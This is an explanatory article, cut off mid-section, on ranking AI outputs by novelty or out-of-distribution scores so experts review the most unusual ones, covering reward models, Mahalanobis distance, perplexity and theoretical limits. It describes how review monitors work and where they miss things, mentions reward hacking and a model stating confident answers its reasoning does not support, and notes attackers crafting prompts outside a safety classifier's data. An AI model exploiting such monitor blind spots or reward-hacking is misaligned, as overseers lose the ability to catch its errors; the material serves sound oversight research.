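# Novelty and out-of-distribution scores for choosing which AI outputs experts review

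## How novelty is used to pick outputs for expert review

Novelty-based review is a way to choose which AI outputs a human expert should read. A program compares each output with texts that people have already reviewed or that were used in training, and gives high scores to outputs unlike any of them. Experts read the highest-scoring outputs, and automatic checks cover the rest. The method borrows from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the machine learning task of recognising inputs that come from a different source, or distribution, than the data a model learned from.

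Language models produce far more text than any staff can read, so only some outputs can go to expert review, which *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes as expensive and slow. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that at the AI developer Anthropic, automated monitors check samples of internal traffic, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining trajectories (records of what an AI agent did on a task) by hand each week.

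### The parts of the system

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft replies to patients' questions about their medicines. The model writes 20,000 drafts a week, but two pharmacists can read only 200 of them.

The model that produces the outputs, here the drafting model, is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define a policy as a mapping from everything an agent has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. For a language model, that history is the prompt plus the text so far, and the next action is the next token (a word or part of one).

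Preference data consists of pairs of responses with a label for the better one. For example, a pharmacist sees two replies to the same question about ibuprofen and marks the one she would rather send. AI companies collect such labels too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of its crowd workers. A reward model learns from the pairs to estimate the pharmacist's opinion of any draft as a number, perhaps 0.9 for a clear dosing instruction and 0.2 for one that omits a warning. It can score all 20,000 drafts. Leike and colleagues consider this one of the main attractions of reward models, since the user no longer has to give feedback on every interaction.

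An embedding is a vector of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text. Similar texts have nearby vectors, so two drafts about ibuprofen doses are close together, and a draft that switches to Latin verse is far from both. The review budget is the number of outputs that experts can examine in a period, here 200 drafts a week, or 1% of the total.

AUROC is the usual measure of how well a detector ranks things. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong draft a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones by their distance from the centre of the safe embeddings. Straight-line distance reached an AUROC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the safe texts vary in each direction,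 reached 0.944.

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful review list, because it measures the whole ranking and the pharmacists see only the top 1%. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 drafts are wrong, and a detector ranks 200 correct but unusual drafts first, then all 400 wrong ones, then the rest. Its AUROC would be 0.99, but the pharmacists would find no errors in the 200 drafts they read.

### The review loop

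Each week a program passes every new draft through an embedding network, and a scoring function turns the resulting vector into a single number. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, write this as f(x) = d(g(x)), where g produces the embedding of a text x and d produces the score. A higher score means the text is more likely to be out-of-distribution (OOD). Detectors of this kind normally compare the score with a threshold, but a team that can review only 200 drafts a week can instead sort them by score and review the top 200. After the pharmacists record their verdicts, those drafts are added to the reference set (the collection that defines what is familiar), and the program scores the next week's drafts against the enlarged set.

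Most Different Text Selector, a short script listed on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, is a very simple version of this method. It embeds a folder of documents and averages the vectors of those the user has marked as read. It then measures the cosine similarity between each unread document's vector and that average (how closely the two point in the same direction) and converts the result into a "novelty score" from 0 to 100.

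The choice of scoring function affects whether the loop moves on to other kinds of documents after the user reads an unusual one. Suppose the score is the distance from the average of the documents already read. If the user has read 1,000 documents, reading one more shifts the average only about a thousandth of the way towards the new document, so a second document of the same unusual kind will score nearly as high as the first. With a score based on the distance to the nearest document already read, the second document's score would drop at once.

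The loop adds every reviewed draft to the reference set, including those the pharmacists found to be wrong. A later draft that repeats the mistake then counts as familiar and gets a lower score. Unless somebody has used the verdict to correct the policy, retrain the reward model or write a filter, the loop becomes less likely to show experts the error they have just discovered. Ganguly and colleagues instead build their reference corpus from about 40,000 examples of acceptable text and nothing harmful, so distance from it means departure from acceptable use. The hospital could do the same by adding only approved drafts. Known mistakes that look unusual would then keep returning to the top of the list, which is useful for stopping them but a poor use of review time if the aim is to learn something new.

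### Two purposes of a review

An expert reviewer can catch a bad output before a patient acts on it. Her label can also improve the reward model, which will later score thousands of drafts that nobody reads. These two purposes often require reviewing different outputs.

Suppose 300 of the week's drafts quote an outdated dose limit. Every one of those errors matters to patients, but the first dozen labels would probably provide most of the benefit to the reward model. By contrast, a correct draft about a drug approved last month contains no error to catch. But if the reward model's training data included nothing about the drug and the model scores the draft too low, a label could correct how it scores all similar drafts in the future.

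Teams that use expert review mainly to collect labels may not want the most novel items. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes a labelling loop at Google in which a language model first labels a large pool of data. Clustering then identifies where items labelled positive overlap with items labelled negative, and experts label only those confusing cases. Google retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the cycle, tracking how closely the model and experts agree. According to the post, this cut the training data needed by a factor of up to 10,000 with no loss of performance. The chosen items are ambiguous but need not be novel, since an ambiguous item can lie between two dense clusters of familiar examples.

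Reviewing the most novel drafts for either purpose doesn't give an error rate for all drafts. If the pharmacists find 20 wrong drafts among the 200 most novel, it doesn't follow that 10% of all drafts are wrong. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* treats the problem as one of missing data, for which a standard remedy is to weight each reviewed item by the inverse of its chance of selection. But if only the 200 most novel drafts are reviewed, the other 19,800 have no chance of selection, so no weighting can account for them. A hospital that wants to know its policy's error rate has to use some of its reviews on drafts chosen at random, which would also show whether selecting by novelty finds more errors than selecting at random.

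### From a 2018 proposal to current practice

The idea of sending unfamiliar cases to a person appears early in the literature on reward models. Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed a research programme for making AI agents act as their users intend. It trains a reward model on the user's feedback, then trains a policy to score well with that model. One obstacle they foresaw is that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs from their training distribution. During training, the policy reaches situations that no feedback covers. The reward model needs to be accurate there too, so that it can steer the policy towards good behaviour it hasn't yet tried and away from bad behaviour.

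They saw no clear principled solution. As stopgaps, they suggested widening the training data to cover all relevant cases, or using OOD detection to defer to a human operator. A later passage on uncertainty estimates develops the OOD suggestion and covers both purposes of review. Estimates of the reward model's uncertainty could help to request labels where they are most informative. The agent could also hand over to a person, or act cautiously, on inputs that don't resemble the training distribution.

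The same paper gives two reasons for doubt. It judges that handling OOD states reliably would require better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018. It also raises the possibility that OOD inputs might become very rare if the training data covered the space of natural-language paragraphs densely enough. That would help the reward model but leave few outputs for a novelty score to flag.

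Deferral in this sense differs from the hospital's weekly list because an agent that defers has to decide about each input as it arrives, before acting. It therefore needs a threshold, and the number of referrals rises and falls with the traffic, whereas a review team fills a fixed number of places. Safety engineers remain interested in OOD detection more broadly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance* (2025) surveys techniques that could support safety arguments at various points in a system's development and gives caveats for engineers who adopt them.

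Anthropic now selects unusual outputs for human review on a large scale, using a language model instead of a distance score. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from training and had another of its models summarise each one and rate the summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. For its larger review of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic says it used a summarising tool on about 1.5 million training episodes to find recurring behaviours and "rare-but-notable" ones. Claude models read roughly 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims directly.

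The motive for having a language model look for notable behaviour is close to that for a novelty score. In a 2025 post on monitoring by summarisation, Anthropic pointed out that classifiers typically learn to identify a specific set of harms, so they have difficulty finding unanticipated ones. Having people read everything left unflagged would be impractical at that scale and could intrude on privacy. However, the language model weighs seriousness as well as strangeness, while a distance score measures only strangeness. The clearest concerning pattern in the Opus 5 review was a tendency to state a confident final answer that the model's own reasoning didn't support, mostly in mathematics. A search for unfamiliar transcripts alone might well have missed this fault because it was recurring.

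*Watch the Weights* (2025), a study of how to audit fine-tuned language models, used a method closer to distance scoring. It ran a million transcripts through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest cosine similarity to each of a set of directions in the model's internal representations. A language model flagged interesting results, and the researchers examined a subset by hand.

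Commercial systems have to select outputs for review under time pressure. A talk at the AI Engineer Summit in 2025 described a medical-records product whose inputs vary so much that unfamiliar cases keep arriving, and a new kind of case may reach the customer before any reviewer has seen it. To choose what people should review, the speaker started with a language model acting as judge. Embeddings are also used for monitoring, but often for a different purpose. The survey *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) describes comparing embeddings to detect semantic drift, a change in the meaning of the data over time. Detecting that this month's questions differ from last month's doesn't identify which 200 drafts the pharmacists should review.

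### The argument in four premises

Novelty is appealing because it requires no list of errors. A filter for known mistakes can miss a mistake that nobody has described, whereas a novelty score needs only examples of what is already familiar. Ganguly and colleagues make the same point about attacks on language models, where an attacker only has to find a form of prompt outside the safety classifier's training data, while the defender has to keep extending a catalogue of known attacks. The argument needs four premises to support using novelty to decide which outputs experts review.

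1. Reviewers can specify the reference set. For the hospital it might be the preference data, the drafts that pharmacists have already read, or the policy's training text, and a draft can be familiar by one of these and novel by another.
2. A score measures distance from that set. It has to rise with differences that matter to a pharmacist, and not merely with length or formatting.
3. Distant outputs are more often wrong, or the reward model more often misjudges them.
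4. Reviewing distant outputs uses the budget better than choosing outputs at random.

A novelty score could measure distance perfectly and still be useless for review if unusual drafts were as accurate as ordinary ones. The premise about errors combines two claims, one for each purpose of review. Using novelty to catch bad drafts requires that distant drafts are wrong more often, while using it to collect useful labels requires that the reward model misjudges them more often. If the reward model correctly gives a wrong draft a low reward, an automatic check can hold the draft back without a pharmacist. Wrong drafts that the reward model scores highly are a bigger problem, and training a policy against the reward model encourages them (reward hacking).

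The premise about the budget can fail even if the other three hold. With 400 wrong drafts in 20,000, a random 200 will contain 4 wrong ones on average. If one in ten of the most novel drafts is wrong, the pharmacists find 20 instead, a fivefold gain. But if unfamiliar drafts take three times as long to check, the pharmacists get through only about 67 and find 6 or 7 errors. Harmless oddities, such as correct replies in an unusual format, could erase the rest of the gain. The hospital could also rank its drafts by the reward model's uncertainty or by a second language model's assessment, so novelty might be the wrong way to choose the 200 drafts even if it clearly beats random choice.

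## What it means for an output to be novel

An output x is novel only in relation to a reference set R. A team chooses R and a way of measuring difference, and the novelty of x is how far it differs from R by that measure. Changing either choice can move the same draft from the top of the pharmacists' list to the bottom.

OOD detection is slightly different because it concerns the source an item came from rather than how the item compares with a collection. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats it as a hypothesis test of whether a single item x came from the reference distribution P or from some other distribution Q. A reference set is only a finite sample from P, so a draft can resemble nothing in the set and still come from P. The reviewed drafts are also not a fair sample of the policy's output,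 since the review loop selects unusual drafts more often.

### Three reference sets

The hospital could compare a draft with the policy's training data (mostly internet text), with the preference data behind the reward model, or with the drafts that pharmacists have already read. Suppose a patient asks how to avoid colds, and the policy replies that a daily gram of vitamin C will prevent them. This is a common internet myth, so the reply closely resembles the policy's training data. If the preference data covers only prescription medicines, the same reply is novel to the reward model's labels. Other drafts give other patterns:

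| Draft | Policy's training data | Preference data | Reviewed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin C prevents colds | Familiar | Novel | Novel |
| Correct reply about a drug approved last month, after pharmacists have read a dozen like it | Novel | Novel | Familiar |
| Standard ibuprofen advice in the first week of review | Familiar | Familiar | Novel |

An output's distance from the training data helps indicate whether the policy was trained on anything similar. Its distance from the preference data helps indicate whether the reward model was trained on similar drafts, and its distance from the reviewed outputs helps indicate whether an expert would be repeating earlier work. None of these distances measures whether the output is true. The vitamin C reply is wrong partly because the claim appears so often in the policy's training data, and a novelty score based on that data would rank the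 reply near the bottom.

Reward models usually start from a language model trained on a great deal of internet text. The vitamin C reply may therefore be novel relative to the preference data even though the reward model has already learned the myth, and the model might then score the reply highly. The choice of comparison data also depends on what a review team can access. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, avoided scores based on distance from a reward model's training set because developers don't always release that data. The only set a review team always has is the outputs it has already reviewed.

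### Prompts, responses and pairings

An output can be novel because of its prompt, its response or the combination of the two. A question about ibuprofen in Welsh may be an unfamiliar prompt with a routine answer. A reply in Latin verse to an ordinary question is an unfamiliar response. A combination can be unfamiliar even when both parts are familiar. For example, a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby, and the policy replies with the standard adult dose. The pharmacists have seen that question and that reply hundreds of times, but never together. A novelty score computed from the response alone would be low, even though the draft is dangerous.

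LeVine and colleagues tested the effects of changing prompts and responses separately, using a small reward model that scored summaries. They translated the English prompts, the English responses or both into French, Spanish and German, and checked how often the model still picked the summary that people preferred. Accuracy was 72.3% with everything in English, 70.3% with translated prompts, 65.7% with translated responses and 64.4% with both translated. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected. A reward model that hardly reacts to the prompt is probably scoring the response on its own, which is a weakness rather than robustness because the model would be poor at detecting responses that don't fit their prompts.

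Larger and newer reward models also have trouble judging whether a response fits its prompt. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt for each that asks for exactly that style. For example, one prompt calls for a terse legal definition of armed robbery and another for a chatty explanation for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 70% accuracy on these tests.

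Scoring the prompt and response together can detect odd pairings, but an odd prompt then raises the score of every response to it, even routine ones. The program could subtract the average score of other responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tried this on reward scores in *Poolwise*. The ranking of responses to each prompt stayed the same, but when they kept the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the kept responses were less helpful than without the subtraction. This held for all six main reward models, with drops of 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some prompts had better responses than others, and the subtraction discarded that information. Unusual prompts may likewise get worse responses, so a review team shouldn't assume that prompt novelty is just noise.

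### Topic, style and distance

A draft can be unfamiliar because of its subject or its wording. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) makes this distinction precise for classifiers. Semantic features correlate with the label the classifier has to predict, while background features are independent of it. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "movie" changes to "book" but "beautifully" still signals praise. A request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking assistant is a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a class that was not in the assistant's training data.

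Background shifts can be very easy to detect but harmless. Arora and colleagues trained one model on short film reviews to tell positive opinions from negative ones, and another to measure perplexity (how improbable a text is, averaged over its tokens). Perplexity separated the film reviews from Yelp reviews of businesses with an AUROC of 0.987. The opinion classifier was 93.8% accurate on the film reviews and 94.4% on the Yelp reviews, so an expert reading the flagged reviews would have found errors no more often than in the film reviews. Other background shifts greatly reduced accuracy. A classifier of logical relations between sentences lost 22.6 points on a dataset from another domain.

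Detectors that are good at one kind of shift are often bad at the other. When the novel examples came from unseen news categories, perplexity reached an AUROC of only 0.602, while the classifier's own confidence reached 0.789. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) introduces a detector that performed poorly on a semantic shift but outperformed all the detectors it was compared with on a background shift, where some of them did worse than chance.

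Whether a difference counts as background or semantic depends on the label. If pharmacists judge only medical accuracy, the language of a reply is background. If they judge whether the reply helps the patient, language is semantic, because a Polish reply doesn't help someone who reads only English. The distinction comes from classifiers and applies only loosely to drafts, because free text has no fixed list of classes. Even a small edit can be semantic, since changing "mg" to "ml" can completely change the dose.

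Both kinds of shift come in degrees. A near-OOD draft differs slightly from the reference set, like a reply about a new painkiller with a lower maximum dose than its relatives. A far-OOD draft differs greatly, like the Latin verse. There is no agreed boundary between the two, and where it falls depends on how the program represents text. Near-OOD items are harder to detect. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect pictures of dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats.

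Near-OOD responses may also be more dangerous than far-OOD ones. LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, using a higher probability of change to represent a larger shift. When the responses were lightly scrambled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. When they were heavily scrambled, its confidence also fell and matched its accuracy even better than on clean text. The researchers don't claim that scrambled words represent any real shift, and heavy scrambling may make the original preference labels meaningless. But the results for the translated responses resembled those for lightly scrambled ones, which suggests that scrambling alone doesn't explain the overconfidence.

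### Rarity, anomaly, low confidence and ambiguity

Several other properties overlap with novelty, and a score designed for one of them will sometimes give the wrong answer for another.

Rarity means that a kind of output seldom occurs. For example, the hospital may have only three patients taking a drug for an inherited enzyme disorder. Once pharmacists have read one draft about that drug, a second draft about it is still rare but no longer novel relative to the reviewed set.

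An anomaly is an item that differs markedly from the rest of the data. Li and colleagues point out that it may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any shift. A shift can also occur without producing anomalies. If a manufacturer recalls a blood-pressure tablet on Monday, the policy might write 500 nearly identical drafts about the recall by Friday. These drafts would form a dense cluster, so a search for outliers within the week's batch would miss them, even though no earlier draft mentions the recall.

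Novelty differs from low confidence because a model can be confident in a novel output. For example, a policy can write fluent, assured dosing instructions for a drug that doesn't exist. Li and colleagues measured the same mismatch in a text classifier that was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar texts, its uncertainty scores also accepted more than 92% of the texts from each of two other datasets. More data doesn't solve the problem in principle. With unlimited examples of cats and dogs, a classifier's uncertainty about its parameters would vanish, but pictures of aeroplanes would still be out-of-distribution.

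In cases of real ambiguity, competent people disagree or several answers are right. Pharmacists may have read a hundred drafts about whether someone with mildly reduced kidney function can take ibuprofen for two days and still disagree about the next one. Li and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in images that contain several objects and so have several correct labels. Classifiers were uncertain about these images even though they came from the training distribution, and uncertainty scores separated them from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

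### Theoretical limits

One natural definition is that an output is novel if it has low probability density under the reference distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that ranking outputs by density gives results that depend on the coordinates in which the data are written, even if the density is known exactly.

Suppose an embedding were a single number x between 0 and 1, with density p(x) = 2x. A draft at 0.9 has density 1.8 and a draft at 0.1 has density 0.2, so the draft at 0.1 appears more novel. Storing z = x³ instead loses no information, since a cube root recovers x, but it squeezes the small values together and raises their density. The new density is the old one divided by the slope of the map, 3x², which gives 2/(3x). The draft at x = 0.9 now has density 0.74 and the draft at x = 0.1 has density 6.7, so the draft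 at x = 0.9 appears more novel.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of points by density. They assume continuous data with a density above zero everywhere in a convex region. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The argument applies to density scores computed on embeddings because embeddings are continuous. A string of tokens is discrete, so it has a probability instead of a density, and relabelling the strings can't change that probability. Le Lan and Dinh note that choices such as how to split text into tokens can cause similar trouble for these probabilities. A density score on a sensible embedding may still work, but the embedding already contains assumptions about what is unusual, and replacing it can reorder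 the pharmacists' list even when the drafts stay the same.

The ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same slope, which cancels. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik argue that such ratios are the principled basis for detection. But somebody has to specify the second density, which amounts to guessing what novel outputs look like. Li and colleagues illustrate how much that guess matters with familiar data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar data that follow one centred on 2. A badly wrong model of the familiar data, centred far to the left, is a better detector than a perfect model, because it ranks items by how far right they lie.

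Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a broader limit, that no novelty score can detect every unfamiliar distribution. A novelty score reduces each item to one number, so many different items share the same score. For any such score, some other distribution Q has exactly the same distribution of scores as P, so the detector can do no better than chance at telling them apart. For instance, a score based on distance from the centre of the reference embeddings could miss a new kind of draft that lies in one unusual direction but at ordinary distances. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) extends the proof to show that two different unfamiliar distributions can be indistinguishable from P and from each other.

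The proof allows Q to be anything, so it shows only that no score covers every possibility, not that a detector will miss the drafts a hospital cares about. A team therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty matter and test the score on those.

Le Lan and Dinh disagree with Zhang and colleagues about why density models fail in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that an item P could never produce has zero density in any coordinates, so a perfect model would always detect it. They blame the failures on imperfect models and show that a small error is enough. If a million legitimate items are equally probable, a model that moves just 1% of the total probability to 10,000 illegitimate items makes each of them slightly more probable than any legitimate one, while the average log-probability of the legitimate items falls by only 0.01. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that familiar and unfamiliar data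 are ever so cleanly separated, since even slight random noise makes them overlap. Their doubt seems justified for text from a language model. The usual output layer gives every token some probability, so the policy could write any string unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens.

Other results concern when a detector can learn the boundary from familiar examples alone. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if, for every permitted pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its family of classifiers can achieve as examples accumulate. No algorithm succeeds if all pairs are permitted, including overlapping ones. Forbidding overlap isn't enough when the family of classifiers has limited flexibility (a finite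 VC dimension) and can accept infinitely many points as familiar.

These are worst-case results, so a detector could still work well on most real data. Fang and colleagues also find that, with a finite number of possible familiar distributions and a bounded feature space, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can come close to the best possible error on the familiar data and on all the unfamiliar data that might accompany it. They conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, but that nobody should expect a universal detector.

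Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be unlearnable without a gap between familiar and unfamiliar items, even if the algorithm may use as many examples as each particular case needs. If every unfamiliar item lies more than some known distance τ from all familiar ones, the algorithm can accept items within τ of a reference example and flag everything else. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar item, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the reference set grows.

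A hospital can't rely on such a gap. If a draft recommends 4,000 mg of ibuprofen instead of 400 mg, its embedding is probably closer to the correct draft's than the embeddings of two correct drafts about different drugs are to each other. To flag the wrong dose, the hospital would have to set τ so low that it would also flag most correct drafts, unless the reference set already contained a near-copy of each one.

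## How novelty scores are computed

A scoring function compares each new draft with a summary of the reference set. The summary may be a language model trained on the set, the mean and spread of its embeddings, the embeddings themselves, or a network that has learned to compress and restore them. The choice determines how much data and computing power the hospital needs and which unusual drafts the score will miss.

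### Perplexity

Perplexity needs only the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens of a text. For a draft of T tokens it equals

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)).

The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, and 50 if it gives every token 1/50. The policy already computes these probabilities as it writes, so using them for the score takes almost no extra compute. But that score measures familiarity relative to the policy's own training data, and most drafts score low because the policy mostly picks high-probability tokens. To measure familiarity relative to the drafts that pharmacists have read, the hospital would have to train a second language model on those drafts.

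Averaging over tokens hides small changes. Suppose a draft has 100 tokens with a probability of 1/2 each, and the policy replaces one of them with a wrong dose that has a probability of 1/1,000. The perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.13, and would rise even less in a longer draft.

Some words are improbable in any text, so a common refinement compares two language models. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tests the score −log(L(x)/L_bg(x)), where L is the likelihood under a model trained on the reference text and L_bg is the likelihood under a background model trained on the same text with random noise added. The background model is meant to learn general word statistics but not meaning, so dividing by its likelihood should leave only the part that depends on meaning. The researchers warn that the background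 model can still learn meaning from the noisy text, and its training results varied a lot.

### Why foreign data can have higher likelihood

A model trained to assign high likelihood to its training data can assign even higher likelihood to quite different data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then measured the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of photographs of house numbers. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house-number photographs 2.389, where a lower value means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, or dimensions, so the likelihood of the house-number photographs was higher by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

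The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing (2.958) and tested on handwritten digits (1.833), and with two other types of generative model. In the reverse of the first case, a model trained on house numbers gave the CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood, as expected.

Part of the explanation is that likelihood rewards simplicity. If texts or images come from a source Q and a model p scores them, their average log-likelihood is

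−KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the model fits the source. The second is the source's entropy, or how varied its items are. The first term always lowers a foreign source's average likelihood, but if the source's items are much alike, its low entropy can more than offset this. *Resultant* (2024) discusses this decomposition but describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

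Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, address the related puzzle of why these models never generate the foreign images to which they give such high likelihood. They answer that a region can have high density but so little volume that it contains almost no probability. For example, suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over a flat disc and puts 0.1% in a distant needle. If each shape has a standard deviation of 1 along its long directions and 0.0001 along its thin ones, the density is about ten times higher at the needle's centre than at the disc's, yet only one sample in a thousand would come from the needle. The researchers therefore treat an item as familiar only if it has high likelihood and the region around it has enough dimensions to contain a substantial amount of probability.

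The entropy explanation applies directly to perplexity, but the needle explanation doesn't, because it is about densities. A policy that gets stuck repeating one sentence usually produces text with very low perplexity, even though a pharmacist would consider the draft abnormal. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, found that a summariser trained on BBC articles had lower perplexity on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail than on BBC ones. The summariser often produced "All images are copyrighted" for CNN articles, and stock phrases like this may partly explain the lower perplexity.

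### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance replaces the language model with two summaries of the reference embeddings, their mean m and their covariance matrix S, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The squared distance of a draft with embedding x is

(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first reflecting a draft's length and the second its formality. The reference drafts have a mean of (0, 0). They vary a lot in length (variance 9) but little in formality (variance 0.25), and the two are uncorrelated. Draft A is at (3, 0) and draft B is at (0, 1.5), so A is twice as far from the mean in Euclidean distance. But A's squared Mahalanobis distance is 3²/9 = 1, while B's is 1.5²/0.25 = 9. A is one standard deviation longer than average, which is common, whereas B is three standard deviations more formal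 than average.

This score also measures likelihood if the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions). The negative log density at x is then a constant plus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so B's density is e⁻⁴ (about 1/55) times A's.

Scoring is fast once the program has m and S. In *RAINPROOF*'s tests on translation models (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022), fitting took 40 seconds and scoring took 0.003 seconds per item. Getting enough reference drafts is harder. For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, S contains 500,500 different values, and the formula needs at least 1,001 reference drafts, because with fewer S has no inverse. The pharmacists, reading 200 drafts a week, would need more than five weeks to read that many. Adding a small constant to each variance makes S invertible, but the constant then largely determines the score in directions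 where the reference drafts hardly vary.

A single mean and covariance also poorly describe data that form several clusters. Suppose half of the reference drafts cluster around (−10, 0) and half around (10, 0), each with a variance of 1 in both directions. The overall mean is (0, 0), where there are no drafts, and the overall variance is 101 horizontally and 1 vertically. A garbled draft that mixes the two kinds and lands at (0, 0) would score 0, the lowest possible novelty score, while a typical draft at (10, 0) would score 0.99.

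Darrin and colleagues found signs of this problem in text generators. They reduced a translation model's embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them, and the points formed several groups instead of one cloud around the mean. For classifiers, the standard remedy is to measure the distance to the nearest class instead:

min over classes c of (x − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m_c),

where m_c is the mean of class c and S describes the variation within classes. In the two-cluster example, the empty midpoint would then score 100. Podolskiy and colleagues used this formula to detect customer requests that a dialogue system couldn't handle. It suited their data because fine-tuning on the class labels had pulled each class into a tight cluster. On one dataset with 150 classes, the average cosine similarity was 0.96 between a request and the centre of its class, and about 0 between the centres of different classes.

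Darrin and colleagues point out that free text has no such labels. The hospital could group its drafts by drug or with a clustering algorithm, but it would have to choose the number of groups, and a group with few drafts gives a poor estimate of its mean. A single Gaussian can be useful even when its shape doesn't fit the data. In Darrin and colleagues' tests on dialogue, its score beat the other established scores they tried.

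### Relative distance and trained classifiers

Some directions in an embedding vary a great deal in all text, so a large distance along them reveals little about the reference set in particular. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by fitting a second Gaussian to a broad background corpus and subtracting the distance to it:

relative score = squared distance to the reference set − squared distance to the background.

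Suppose the background drafts also have a mean of (0, 0), with variances of 9 for length and 4 for formality. Draft A's squared distance is 1 from both sets, so its relative score is 0. Draft B's squared distance is 9 from the reference set and 1.5²/4 = 0.56 from the background, so its relative score is about 8.44. B's formality is unusual for the hospital but ordinary among the background drafts, which suggests that B is another kind of text.

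Ren and colleagues adapted this score to text generators. To score their summariser's inputs, they fitted the reference Gaussian to 10,000 examples from its training data and the background Gaussian to 10,000 web pages. To score its outputs, they fitted the reference to human-written summaries and the background to the model's own summaries of the web pages, so they didn't need to find human summaries of those pages. They also expected the model's summaries of unfamiliar pages to contain more faults, which would increase the contrast with good summaries.

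Subtraction can also miss a draft that is far from both the reference set and the background. A draft C at (300, 0) has a squared distance of 10,000 from each, so its relative score is 0, the same as A's. The hospital could guard against this by also checking the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

A program can also train a classifier to tell reference text from background text. Ren and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the embeddings and used the log-odds that a text came from the background as the novelty score. Log-odds preserve the ranking better than probabilities, since log-odds of 10 and 20 both give a probability that rounds to 1.000.

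If both sets are Gaussian and equally large, the log-odds equal half the relative Mahalanobis score plus a constant. If they also have the same covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, which is what logistic regression computes. But logistic regression on the raw coordinates can't use differences in spread. In the example, the two sets have the same mean, so it would find no useful weights and give A, B and C the same score.

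A classifier also depends heavily on the background text, because it learns only what separates the two sets it was trained on. Ren and colleagues noticed that their classifier gave near-OOD and far-OOD texts largely overlapping scores, while the relative distance placed near-OOD texts between familiar and far-OOD ones. That ordering matters to a hospital that reviews only the 200 highest-scoring outputs.

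### Nearest neighbours and local outlier factor

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new draft's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored reference embeddings. The method makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, which Lang and colleagues contrast with the strong assumption that Mahalanobis distance makes. In the two-cluster example, a draft at the empty midpoint would be about 10 away from its neighbours and would score high without anyone having to identify the clusters.

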